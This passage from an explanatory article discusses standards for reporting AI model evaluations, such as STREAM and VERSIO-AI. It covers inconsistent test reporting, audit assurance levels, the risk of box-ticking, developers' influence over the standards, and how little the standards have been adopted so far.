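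Another group of researchers has proposed that the EU set up a task force on standards for evaluating general-purpose AI models. They argue that the EU can act now and that its work could lead to coordinated international standards. The AI Office could staff the task force and require it to keep the standards current, whereas VERSIO-AI and STREAM depend on a few researchers who may move on to other work. The EU doesn't appear to have created the task force, but the AI Office has started on a narrower question. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on June 12, the office asked experts what qualifications and independence it should require of outside evaluators, and it planned a workshop for July.

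### What a common standard would make possible

Companies sometimes run the same test in different ways, so their scores can't be compared. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. In its report on o3, OpenAI used an easier form, in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended form, in which the model has to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. Readers of OpenAI's report could have concluded that the newer model was no better at this work.

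Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. Their comparison was also flawed, as they disclose, because the experts took a harder form of the virology test than the model did.

Auditors also need a fixed text to check against. The EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly require audits of how companies evaluate their models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). But under the EU Code, companies whose models could pose systemic risks must give outside evaluators free access, and some people think this implies a need for independent auditors. One proposal would grade such audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", from AAL-1,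 a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The labels could be confusing because NIST already uses AAL1 to AAL3 to grade login methods.

A bank that buys an AI system could require its supplier to report test results "according to VERSIO-AI v1.2, items 1 to 13". The supplier would know what it had to disclose throughout the contract, even if version 2 added ten items. A legislature could also cite a specific version of a reporting standard, but it would have to update the citation, which OSHA has struggled to do in its forklift rules.

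### Is it too early?

NIST kept many evaluation methods out of the main part of its outline because they are still changing. A standard can lock in a poor method.

Reporting standards are less exposed to this problem than standards for the tests themselves, because a company that follows STREAM can use whatever prompts it likes as long as it describes them. But a list of things to report still reflects the technology available when it was written. OpenAI introduced the first models with a reasoning mode in late 2024, so a checklist from early that year would have missed a setting that VERSIO-AI now treats as essential. VERSIO-AI will also miss new settings until it is updated. A version number makes this easier to manage, since authors can report a new setting at once and cite the next version of the standard when it comes out.

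A single format may also fit some tests badly. STREAM's criteria cover only benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance for uplift studies. According to UK AISI, officials from the network of government AI institutes agreed that templates for outside evaluators could be useful but left open how flexible the templates should be. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how member companies arrange "fit-for-purpose" outside assessments "where appropriate", wording that leaves the companies a lot of room to decide which outside tests they need.

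### Box-ticking and who writes the boxes

A company could fill in every field of a checklist without telling readers much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague prompts with specific ones. For example, they require a report to include the question writers' experience, because almost any sentence would satisfy a request to "describe how the test was developed". They also had five people use a late draft to score two model reports, then reworded the criteria based on their feedback.

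Some of the risk remains because STREAM gives one point for each criterion, regardless of its importance. A company can therefore raise its score by stating the number of questions while leaving out how it got the model to perform at its best. Authors tend to report what is easy. Reviewers compared 159 papers on medical uses of language models with another checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, and found that 96.9 percent gave the model's version but only 6.3 percent stated whether the model had access to the web.

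STREAM also scores only how well a company reports a test, so an accurate description of a bad test could get full marks. The reporting is still useful, because outsiders can criticise a bad test only after the company has described it. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe, but a regulator or journalist who sees "28 criteria, fully compliant" may not realise that the score covers only the reporting.

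Developers could also shape the rules to suit themselves. In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described the usual practice as one in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". STREAM doesn't change who writes the tests. It was also written with advice from AI companies and designed to add little to their safety teams' work, and criteria that reviewers thought might reveal sensitive information were adapted or removed.

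There are good reasons to involve AI companies in writing evaluation standards, since they hold most of the information and can ignore a voluntary standard that asks too much. STREAM includes several criteria that no company met when Reed and colleagues checked, which suggests that developers didn't simply write down what they already did. Independent evaluators have interests too, because a rule that requires outside testing brings them work. Patent owners had a similar stake in the technology standards that Baron and colleagues studied. A standards body can limit this influence by balancing its committees and publishing objections, while a small group of authors has to rely on readers to notice it.

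### What the word "standard" leaves out

STREAM's title calls it a standard, and so do the organisers of the AI Evaluator Forum. The word suggests agreement among everyone with a stake in the subject, but STREAM had eight authors and 23 reviewers and, unlike an ISO standard, didn't have to pass a vote. That is normal for a research paper, but a law that cited STREAM would turn its authors' choices into legal requirements.

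Some of those choices aren't technical. Under STREAM, a company should state which score would show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The company picks that score, and so decides how much risk other people should accept. A report could meet the criterion with a threshold that most of the public would reject. Calling STREAM a standard can make that decision look like a matter of measurement, and people who might want a say, such as those who live near a laboratory, may not realise that it is open to dispute.

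Better reporting can also expose such choices. Once a company publishes its threshold, critics no longer have to guess at it and can ask why it chose 40 percent when novices score 30. This only works if somebody outside the company can act on the answer, and a reporting standard can't give anyone that power.

### Little sign of uptake

No leading AI company appears to have said that it follows STREAM. Reed and colleagues scored the 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard did, so the scores are a baseline for measuring later adoption.

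| Report | Best result for a single test | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 met at least partly | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

Reed and colleagues compared the reports on 23 criteria. For 16 of them, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. No report met the remaining seven, which include giving an example question and stating in advance what result would prove a conclusion wrong. The scoring required judgement. Two analysts usually assessed each test separately, all three authors then settled the differences, and the companies had a chance to object.

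VERSIO-AI is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The auditors found six papers that already met it, at least within a limited scope. Reporting was improving slowly without VERSIO-AI. The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.6 percent in 2023 to 3 percent in early 2026. The share that gave a test date showed no clear trend.

The auditors want authors, journal editors and research funders all to adopt the checklist, because each group reaches only some papers. Editors can enforce it most simply, by refusing papers that lack the two sentences it requires. Funders could help with the expense of testing the best models, a cause of the gap that no checklist can fix. A team without the money may have to use an older model, however carefully it reports doing so. The repeat audit in 2028 could show whether the gap has narrowed, but the auditors note that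 showing whether VERSIO-AI was the reason would take a different kind of study.
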